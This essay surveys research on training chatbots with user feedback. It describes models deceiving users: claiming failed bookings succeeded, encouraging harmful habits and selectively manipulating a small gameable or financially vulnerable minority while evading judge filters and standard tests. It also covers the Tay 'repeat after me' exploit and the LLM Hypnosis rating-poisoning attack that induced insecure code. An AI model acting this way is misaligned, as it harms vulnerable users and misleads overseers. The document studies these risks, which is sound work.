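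The effect on quality ratings is small, but a training process could easily detect it. In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard error of about 0.1. Even with only 800 people, the preference for approval was more than four standard errors from zero.

The main limitation of the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is that it compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not how approval would compare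 with a kind but balanced answer, which is what a good chatbot would presumably give.

This matters most for the live chat, where the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and the disapproving chatbot was told to condemn participants whatever they had done. Some participants may have been in the right, so their greater willingness to apologise may not always have been an improvement. The imagined disputes provide better evidence that approval misleads people, because the approval could at least be compared with a consensus. In all three experiments, participants answered straight after the exchange, so we don't know whether the effects last, and nobody trained a model on the ratings. The experiments support the claim that users would reward sycophancy, but the claim that a developer's training would amplify it rests on cases like GPT-4o.

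### Thanks for work that failed

People in a quarrel at least know their own side of it, but a customer who asks an airline's assistant to cancel a booking can't see the airline's database. The customer may thank the assistant for a cancellation that never happened.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from such reactions for weeks. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters because the study was about assistants that learn on one person's phone or laptop. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to become training examples, and overnight the model trained on those and on recent examples from previous days. In the most relevant runs, the judge was a separate model with fixed weights that read only the user's request and reaction, not the attempt itself.

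One set of runs used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the customer. The judge interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but about 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. For the larger model, only 47 of 232 accepted conversations had succeeded. In one failure, the judge gave full marks to a conversation in which a customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked the agent even though it had not completed the task.

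The proportion of good lessons depends on how often the model succeeds and how often customers seem satisfied after each outcome. If s is the success rate, t is the chance that the judge accepts a success and f is the chance that it accepts a failure, the share of accepted lessons that are real successes is

st / [st + (1 − s)f].

Before any training, the judge accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. It accepted 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones, so airline customers appeared more satisfied after failures. One likely reason is that the right response to some airline requests was to refuse them, and customers rarely thank someone for refusing. The larger model initially solved 18% of retail tasks and 25% of airline tasks. If the same acceptance rates applied to it, about 65% of the retail conversations accepted for training would be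 real successes, but only 6% of the airline ones.

Such errors can also compound. If bad lessons reduced the model's retail success rate from 18% to 5%, the share of good retail lessons would fall from 65% to about 30%, even if customers and the judge behaved as before.

The larger model's score over all test tasks fell from 23% to 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. Models trained only on real successes also declined, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models trained on real successes all finished at 35% and those trained on reactions averaged 2%.

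Most of the study used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. An early version of the judge mistook polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of five models collapsed after their first night of training, mostly failing to complete purchases. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it scored 53 to 60 out of 100, nearly as well as models trained on the true outcome. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but notes that they had received only about two lessons a day.

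Across 97 WebShop runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons in the first two weeks predicted its final score (rank correlation ρ = −0.81). Without the runs that learned from the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp acknowledges that the result is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since the models started at about the same level. Of 20 models with a judge that read reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those finished at 3 or below. Of the other 13, one never received a lesson and finished at 6, and the rest finished at 28 or higher.

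All the users in this study were simulated, and no model learned from another model's users. A large shared model would be much less sensitive to any one session, since a single polite farewell would have almost no effect among a million sessions. But pooling data from many users averages out only the errors that vary from person to person. If customers generally thank an assistant when they can't see that it has failed, more data will help the developer measure their gratitude more precisely without improving its estimate of how often the assistant succeeds.

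### Live tests of reactions and return visits

Two companies have published live tests in which they deliberately selected for a measure of approval or engagement, and both raised that measure. The tests also show that the model's resulting habits depend closely on the measure chosen.

In Meta's test of two chatbots trained to attract "Love" reactions, Han and colleagues found the greatest gains in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The training also lowered safety scores, and it lowered helpfulness scores by 4% for the more cautious version and 16% for the more aggressive one. OpenAI gave a similar account of GPT-4o, in which an added user signal weakened the influence of another reward. Meta, however, measured the trade-off before choosing between versions.

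The reward model had learned some undesirable preferences from users. It sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It gave higher scores to goodbyes, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the cautious version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

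The goodbyes probably explain little of the aggressive version's 28% increase in hearts. If about 2% more messages contained "bye" and each of those was twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone that the researchers noticed throughout the conversations. Staff could find the goodbyes by counting the word "bye", but deciding when warmth becomes harmful is much harder.

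Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters, had already tried rewarding engagement in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model trained on signs of engagement, such as whether a user replied to a message or asked the chatbot to generate a different one. In one set of tests, the chatbot wrote four possible replies each time and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The best system increased average conversation length by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

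Chai's users influenced one another even though the language model's weights didn't change, because a reward model trained on other people's conversations chose the replies they saw. In one series of tests, each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length over the baseline. Chai planned to use new conversations to update the language model and the reward model in turn.

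Conversation length and retention don't measure whether Chai's users were better off. A lonely person may talk for longer because the chatbot comforts them or because it discourages them from leaving. Chai's retention test also allowed selection for lasting influence, because it kept each group of new users on the same system for 30 days.

Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations, while Chai's became better at prolonging them. OpenAI's staff complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. These behaviours are too different to come from a general tendency of chatbots to keep people engaged. A simpler explanation is that selection favoured whatever behaviour raised each system's score, much as Composer's reward encouraged needless questions.

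### Whether better signals would correct the fault

One reply to this evidence is that the developers used poor signals and can replace them with better ones. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Han and colleagues suggest measuring trust and retention, and optimizing for hearts only among responses that already score highly for helpfulness. This restriction should still allow the model to say goodbye when a conversation is over, but not on every turn.

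Longer-term measures have an advantage when people eventually discover the truth. Ben may give a thumbs-up today to a chatbot that praises his plan for a shop, but feel differently in six months if the shop has failed. If training could connect his later opinion to the original advice, it would be more likely to reward honesty.

Return visits are less certain to provide this correction. HH had already done well on daily returns, and by April 2025 the return rate was an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to an adviser who took their side. At Meta, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a person's first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that retention and immediate approval would often favour the same responses. A longer test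 might have given a different result for HH if people had grown tired of the flattery, but there is no public evidence either way.

OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for someone like Ana, who has work to finish and other tools available, but weaker for someone seeking comfort. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but in either case a developer can't treat additional use as evidence of benefit.

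Asking people for a considered opinion months later would be better, but the answers would be harder to use. Ben's shop could fail for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. People may also continue to approve of bad advice if it has changed how they see the situation. Someone convinced that a friend was at fault may still be grateful for that advice a year later, and nobody will ask the friend whether the advice was good.

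For tasks with a checkable result, Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when that user could see the outcome, and combining reactions with independently verified results. Later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, could also help, because they may reveal a failure that the customer didn't notice at first and aren't affected by politeness. Ana's ferry times can be checked this way, but advice about a friendship has no equivalent of a failed test or a returned parcel.

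Developers can also reduce sycophancy without finding a perfect measure of what benefits users. GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found that it was better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is good evidence that sycophancy could be corrected and that a company doesn't have to accept it when training on user feedback.

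Users' preferences then affected the product through management decisions. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would accommodate these users. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, which is different from making the default more flattering for everyone. But that same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company with this target also decides which signals go into the reward and how much each one counts.

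## Users who differ, and manipulation aimed at a few of them

A company decides which reactions count towards the reward, but the people reacting don't all want the same thing. Ana may prefer code without commentary, while Ben wants it explained. Because the pooled objective adds up their scores, training favours, in each context x, the response y with the highest

Σ_u P(u | x) r_u(x, y),

where P(u | x) is the probability that a session with this context belongs to user u. If Ana and Ben send identical requests and the context contains nothing else, the average covers both of them, and one may be disappointed. If the context contains a clue to who is asking, such as Ana's saved note about UTC, the average covers mostly people like her, and the model can learn to answer the two differently.

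### A winner that most people rank second

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but that the reward model can't see. One example is the identity of the person giving the feedback. They analysed the usual way of training a reward model from comparisons, in which people see two responses and pick one. The reward model gives each response a score û and predicts that response a will beat response b with probability

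e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b)).

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the scores rank responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that counts how often an option beats the others. For n responses it is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and a response compared with itself counts as ½. The proof rests on a simple property of the best fit, which makes each response's total of predicted wins equal to its total of actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

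One of their numerical examples could describe how much explanation users want from a coding assistant.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Code only | Short explanation | Long explanation |
| 30% | Short explanation | Long explanation | Code only |
| 10% | Long explanation | Short explanation | Code only |

Most users put "code only" first, and it beats each alternative by 60% to 40%. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.57. The short explanation loses to "code only" but beats the long one by 90% to 10%, so its count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60, the highest of the three. A model trained to maximize the learned score would give everyone a short explanation.

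That may be a sensible compromise, since 40% of users like "code only" least. But in the original example, "code only" has by far the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for the short explanation), because the other 60% value it at 10 and their second choice at only 3. With other values, users could make the same choices even though the short explanation was best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always tell such cases apart.

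The winner can also depend on whether the developer tests an option that few people want. If the developer stops testing long explanations, "code only" wins by 60% to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists related weaknesses of Borda counting, including changes in the result when similar options are added.

A minority of users with a lot at stake can lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students don't learn how they could afford college.

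Later work qualifies these results. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Borda counting can lose only a limited amount of average benefit under a standard model of noisy choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities when only one person judges each pair. The theorem is also limited to comparisons between responses, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single response. A reward model trained on thumbs would favour the response with the highest approval rate, but it would similarly ignore how much each user benefited, because a thumbs-up from someone who urgently needed the answer counts the same as one from someone who mildly liked it.

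Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. A model that predicted a range, and ranked responses by the low end, did so on 13%, but was slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

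### When the context gives users away

Suppose honest replies score 0.6 on average with 98% of users and 0.5 with the other 2%. Manipulative replies score 0.1 with the majority, who recognize the manipulation, but 1.0 with the minority.

| Behaviour | Score with the 98% | Score with the 2% | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.598 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.118 |
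| Manipulative only with the 2% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.608 |

A model does far better by being honest if it can't tell the minority of users from the majority. If it can, it does best by manipulating the minority and treating everyone else well. The majority's feedback punishes only the manipulation they encounter, so it does nothing to discourage manipulation aimed only at the minority.

The model doesn't need to be certain whom it is talking to. If a context leaves a probability p that the user belongs to the minority, manipulation scores higher when

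1.0p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > ½. Starting from a group of 2%, reaching that level takes strong evidence. A clue has to be more than 49 times as common among the minority as among everyone else. A saved profile might provide such a clue, but one ambiguous sentence probably wouldn't.

This learning is also slower when the group is small, but its direction doesn't change. The minority supplies 2% of the data, so its feedback contributes little to each update. But if the majority rarely produces similar contexts, the majority's feedback does almost nothing to favour honesty in them. The main counterweight is generalization, because a neural network that learns honesty from millions of ordinary sessions may also be honest in unusual ones.

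Ordinary product tests could make the problem worse by favoring the targeted version. If the scores are approval rates, an A/B test with a million sessions per version would put it ahead by one percentage point, which is more than 14 standard errors. Staff who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement.

Methods for protecting minorities could fail too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to raise the score of the worst-off group, as one alternative to pooling. It might help the poorer students in the Pell Grant case. In the example above, it would favour manipulation even more strongly than averaging, because manipulation raises the lowest group score from 0.5 to 0.6. The method relies on a group's ratings reflecting its interests, which they don't in this example. A reward model designed to detect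 disagreement might also miss the manipulation, since people who share the telling context all rate the manipulative reply highly.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested in 2024 whether training would produce such a strategy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes four settings, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations.

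| Setting | Situation | What the model learned when all users rewarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it |
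| Politics | The user asks about a contested topic | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the advice setting, where Llama's behaviour was too unrealistic. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the assistant on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it doesn't require them to be paired. The updated model then talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

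Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every user rewarded it. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could sell medicine from her pharmacy and replace it after a win. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

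Not all users would reward such advice, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported the harmful habit, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Other users' notes suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In one demonstration, two users sent almost the same message, and the model gave them different advice depending on their character traits.

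Williams and colleagues ran this test with a 2% minority only in the therapy setting, where the background notes almost labelled the people to target. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, they varied the clues to which users were gameable. The model learned to target people whose favourite colour was red faster than it learned to target people described as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" at first made it more careful. When the clues were very subtle differences in wording, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart after one message from the user but not after two.

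In the hardest version, both groups started with identical messages, and the model had to infer each user's group from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. At those rates, targeting in the 98-to-2 example would lose about 13 times as much among the majority as it gained from the gameable users. Williams and colleagues also expected the rates to depend on how common gameable users are. The 2% result therefore shows what can happen when strong clues are available, but it is weaker evidence about users who reveal little.

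The method of choosing training examples may also have helped a small group have a large effect. If it ranked all users' conversations together, and gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of conversations could make up as much as 32% of the thumbs-up examples. Those users would then have much more influence than they would in a simple average over sessions.

The researchers then asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because the researchers got detailed reasoning only with an extreme prompt, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

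### Safety data, a judge and standard tests

Two obvious remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. The first was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training, which had little effect on harmful behaviour even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. This may be because safety examples about other situations don't change what the model does when it detects a sign that a user can be manipulated.

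They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deception. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success there, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

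In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtler steering.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and scores often barely changed even when all users had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Mixing in safety data sometimes improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger it. A judge model could detect blatant cases when given conversations like those used in training, but normally only the developer has access to these.

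The study is best read as an early demonstration that this failure is possible. The simulated bookings always failed, users in the advice setting always had a good experience after doing something harmful, and none of the ratings came from real people. Conversations lasted one or two turns because training on longer ones was too unstable to show much more harm. Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the failure requires only a small fraction of real users to give similar feedback. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on evaluators' approval led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. But a model normally has no information about a paid evaluator, so that experiment supports the general risk of deception more than the claim about targeting.

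### Later studies of vulnerable and biased users

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a mixture of biased and unbiased users and trained an assistant on 20,000 of the resulting conversations. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became less honest in general. This supports the claim that a minority's feedback can harm a shared model, but it doesn't replicate the targeting result. It may even suggest the opposite, because harm that spreads to other situations is easier for a general test to catch. The paper's tests compare a model's statements under pressure with its apparent beliefs, and they may be more sensitive than the tests used in 2024.

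Their results on how little bad data is needed are less consistent. Mixing 1% incorrect medical answers into ordinary training data reduced one model's honesty score by 25% and another's by 8%. On a separate test of deception, the second model deceived less often with 5% bad data (21.1%) than with none (25.7%).

Current models can also adjust their tactics to a vulnerable person without any training on user feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday scenarios. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it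 recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

To separate targeting from ordinary sales talk, Jiang and colleagues compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite. If e is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as pressure, their measure is

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_no goal,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_no goal,control).

The instruction to promote an option did not mention vulnerability, but in the nine open models τ was 6.7 percentage points for anxious customers and 10.4 for those short of money. Customers who said they knew little were slightly less likely than knowledgeable ones to face such pressure. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money worries. Developers can apparently prevent this behaviour, since GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1% of replies and GPT-5.4-mini used financial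 worries less than the matched statements.

These were responses to instructions, not habits learned from ratings, but they matter for feedback training because they show that many models can already recognise a disclosed weakness and adapt to it. Training would only have to make that behaviour more common. Jiang and colleagues' results also add to the doubts about judge models. When they asked general-purpose models to pick out the exploitative replies in a balanced set of sales pitches, the best averaged about 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 83%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

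In the most relevant human study in Jiang and colleagues' review, Sabour and colleagues (2026) gave participants a GPT-4o adviser with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful. Training on those ratings would have done little to correct the adviser's behavior. In a separate study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work.

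None of these studies trained a model on real users' ratings and then looked for targeting. A developer could do this by adapting τ, giving a model matched messages from vulnerable and other users before and after feedback training, and checking whether exploitation had increased more for the vulnerable ones. This test would catch targeting based on distress or debt, but it would probably miss targeting based on a clue like favourite colour, which nobody would think to test.

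### One score and many behaviours

A model can comfort one user, argue with another and manipulate a third, all with the same weights. If each behaviour raises the score in its own context, all three serve one pooled objective. Different treatment of different users is therefore no evidence that the loop has more than one objective.

There is a reasonable objection to calling such a loop a single optimizer. In the 98-to-2 example, the pooled objective is

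J(θ) = 0.98 J_majority(θ) + 0.02 J_minority(θ).

If the model can always tell the groups apart, and can change its behaviour towards one without affecting the other, then maximizing J is the same as maximizing each part separately. In theory, this looks like two optimizers stored in one file, or thousands if there are enough recognisable groups.

Even then, the loop would link strangers within each group. Two per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 is ten million people. If some of them approve of a manipulative reply, an update can make such replies more likely for the rest, including people who have never used the product before.

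The groups aren't fully separate. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits often carried over to situations that weren't in training. For example, a model trained in the advice setting also lied about failed bookings, although its training included no bookings. Release decisions also connect the groups, because a developer tests and ships a checkpoint as a whole. If a new version writes better code for Ana and Ben but manipulates a small number of lonely people, the developer may release it for the better code and release the manipulation with it.

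## How a few users can steer a shared model, from Tay onward

The gameable users in these simulations changed the model unintentionally, but real users sometimes try to do so deliberately. The best-known attempt involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later. There is little public evidence for the common claim that Tay learned racism from strangers while it talked to them, and most of what exists points to a simpler weakness.

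### What happened to Tay

Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American and talked to people on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. It posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), and some were racist, antisemitic or abusive about feminists.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that these responses reflected how some people were talking to it. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and attributed them to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. He admitted a "critical oversight"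 but didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

An outside analyst, writing on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), reconstructed much of the attack from Twitter and the message board 4chan. 4chan users started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and spent hours provoking Tay more or less at random, without corrupting it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

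Tay had some protection. It gave a canned reply about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that it had filters for vulgarity. In one exchange in the BuzzFeed News article, *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Tay declined to comment when a user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of it. The same user then got the remark by asking Tay to repeat it.

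### How much Tay learned

The analyst first claimed that repeated phrases had become part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after searching for later uses and finding none. The Verge also found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had just typed. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* sums up this view in its subtitle, describing Tay as "backdoored, not turned".

Tay also posted some offensive tweets without being asked to repeat anything. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". BuzzFeed News concluded that Tay had learned abuse from users and begun to produce its own. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) makes the same claim.

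They may be right, but the Gervais tweet is weak evidence. Microsoft had built Tay partly from public data, which no doubt mentioned Hitler often, and a program that recombines phrases could have produced that sentence without learning anything from that day's users. Better evidence would be that, once the attack began, Tay used the attackers' phrases more often in replies to people who had never used them.

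Microsoft had advertised that Tay would learn, but the descriptions of that learning could describe private notes about each user, like Ana's about UTC. Microsoft promised on Tay's website, as quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), that Tay would get smarter with use "so the experience can be more personalized for you". On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. One of Tay's developers said that the more you talked to Tay, the smarter it got "in terms of how she can speak to you", according to the fuller version of her remark in Walker (2016).

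Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described Tay differently in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He wrote that Tay was designed to work users' text into both its personal replies and its tweets by recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. He doubted that this deserved to be called learning. If he was right, Tay's users may have shared a store of text, through which one user's messages could affect what Tay said to others without any change to the weights.

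No public evidence establishes whether Microsoft updated Tay's weights while it was online, whether one person's text entered replies to others, or whether any score guided the process. Even the origin of Tay's repeat function is uncertain. Exploring Possibility Space (2016) infers from the wording of Tay's replies that the function came from an old open-source library of chatbot rules, while ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* says it is still unclear whether the function was built in or learned.

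Later accounts often claim more than the evidence supports. Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE released a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Its *Case Studies Page* states that Tay used conversations "as training data", but cites Lee's apology, which doesn't say that. A later version of the case, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, adds that users skewed Tay's dataset through the repeat function and that Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. The outside analyst could not confirm that claim.

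The repeat function alone let a few people decide what many others saw. Tay's tweets were public, so anyone could make it publish a sentence and then circulate a screenshot. Users could therefore affect one another through what Tay published, even if nothing inside Tay ever changed.

### Learning from users after Tay

Smaller projects provide clearer accounts of bots that learned abuse, although these accounts rest on the developers' word. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 guessing game in which a bot learned from its earlier conversations and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Another developer, quoted on Exploring Possibility Space, said his chatbot turned racist a day or two after he activated it. He traced the change to one vitriolic person in the logs. He left the bot running, and after several months of conversations with other people it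 was much less racist, though it still relapsed occasionally. One person could dominate the bot while it had little data, but lost influence as more people talked to it.

BuzzFeed News notes that Microsoft had already run similar chatbots in China and Japan without a comparable disaster. The Chinese one, XiaoIce, was talking to 15 million people on the social network Weibo by the time Tay launched. Filtering may be part of the reason, since Microsoft later confirmed that XiaoIce avoided certain topics (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Differences between the audiences may also have mattered.

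By 2022 some developers were planning for hostile users from the start. That year Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States, intending to improve it with the conversations it collected. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) say the agent "continually" learns, but explain in a footnote that they would train it in successive large batches and that the model would not change while people were using it. They cite Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do, and describe work on learning methods that could withstand such users.

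Delay gives staff time to check the data, and it also keeps attackers from seeing quick results. Tay's attackers saw each reply within seconds, so they could try dozens of ideas and share the one that worked. Someone who submits bad ratings to a model with a new release every few months can't easily tell which ratings had an effect, or whether any did.

What users can change also depends on what the model learns from. Shuster and colleagues point out that when both sides of a conversation play similar roles, a chatbot can learn to imitate the human side. An attacker then writes the training text directly. An assistant like Ana's can't learn this way, because she doesn't want it to talk like a customer. It has to learn from ratings or complaints, so an attacker can only approve or reject what the model has written. That might seem to make it hard to plant false facts.

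### What a few hundred ratings changed

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this restriction gives. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate replies, like any user, but couldn't write the replies or alter the training data directly. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the attacker's ratings combined with a public dataset of ordinary feedback, mostly using KTO.

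In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, some of which promoted a made-up animal called a wag. Before training, the model picked the false statement in 5% of two-option questions about such inventions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result could mean that the model no longer favored either option, not that it had learned to treat wags as real.

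A test with false financial headlines had a clearer result. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterward, so the attack strengthened an existing weakness.

Open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, were much harder to influence. When asked about the invented animals or the news, the model went back to what it had learned in its original training, even when up to 40% of the examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time.

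Insecure code was the important exception. After just 200 hostile examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. Insecure code is a more serious risk for Ana and Ben than a belief in wags, because the code still runs and they may not notice that the check is missing.

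The attack barely changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed it. When the researchers used direct preference optimization instead of KTO, they reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but it looks much weaker.

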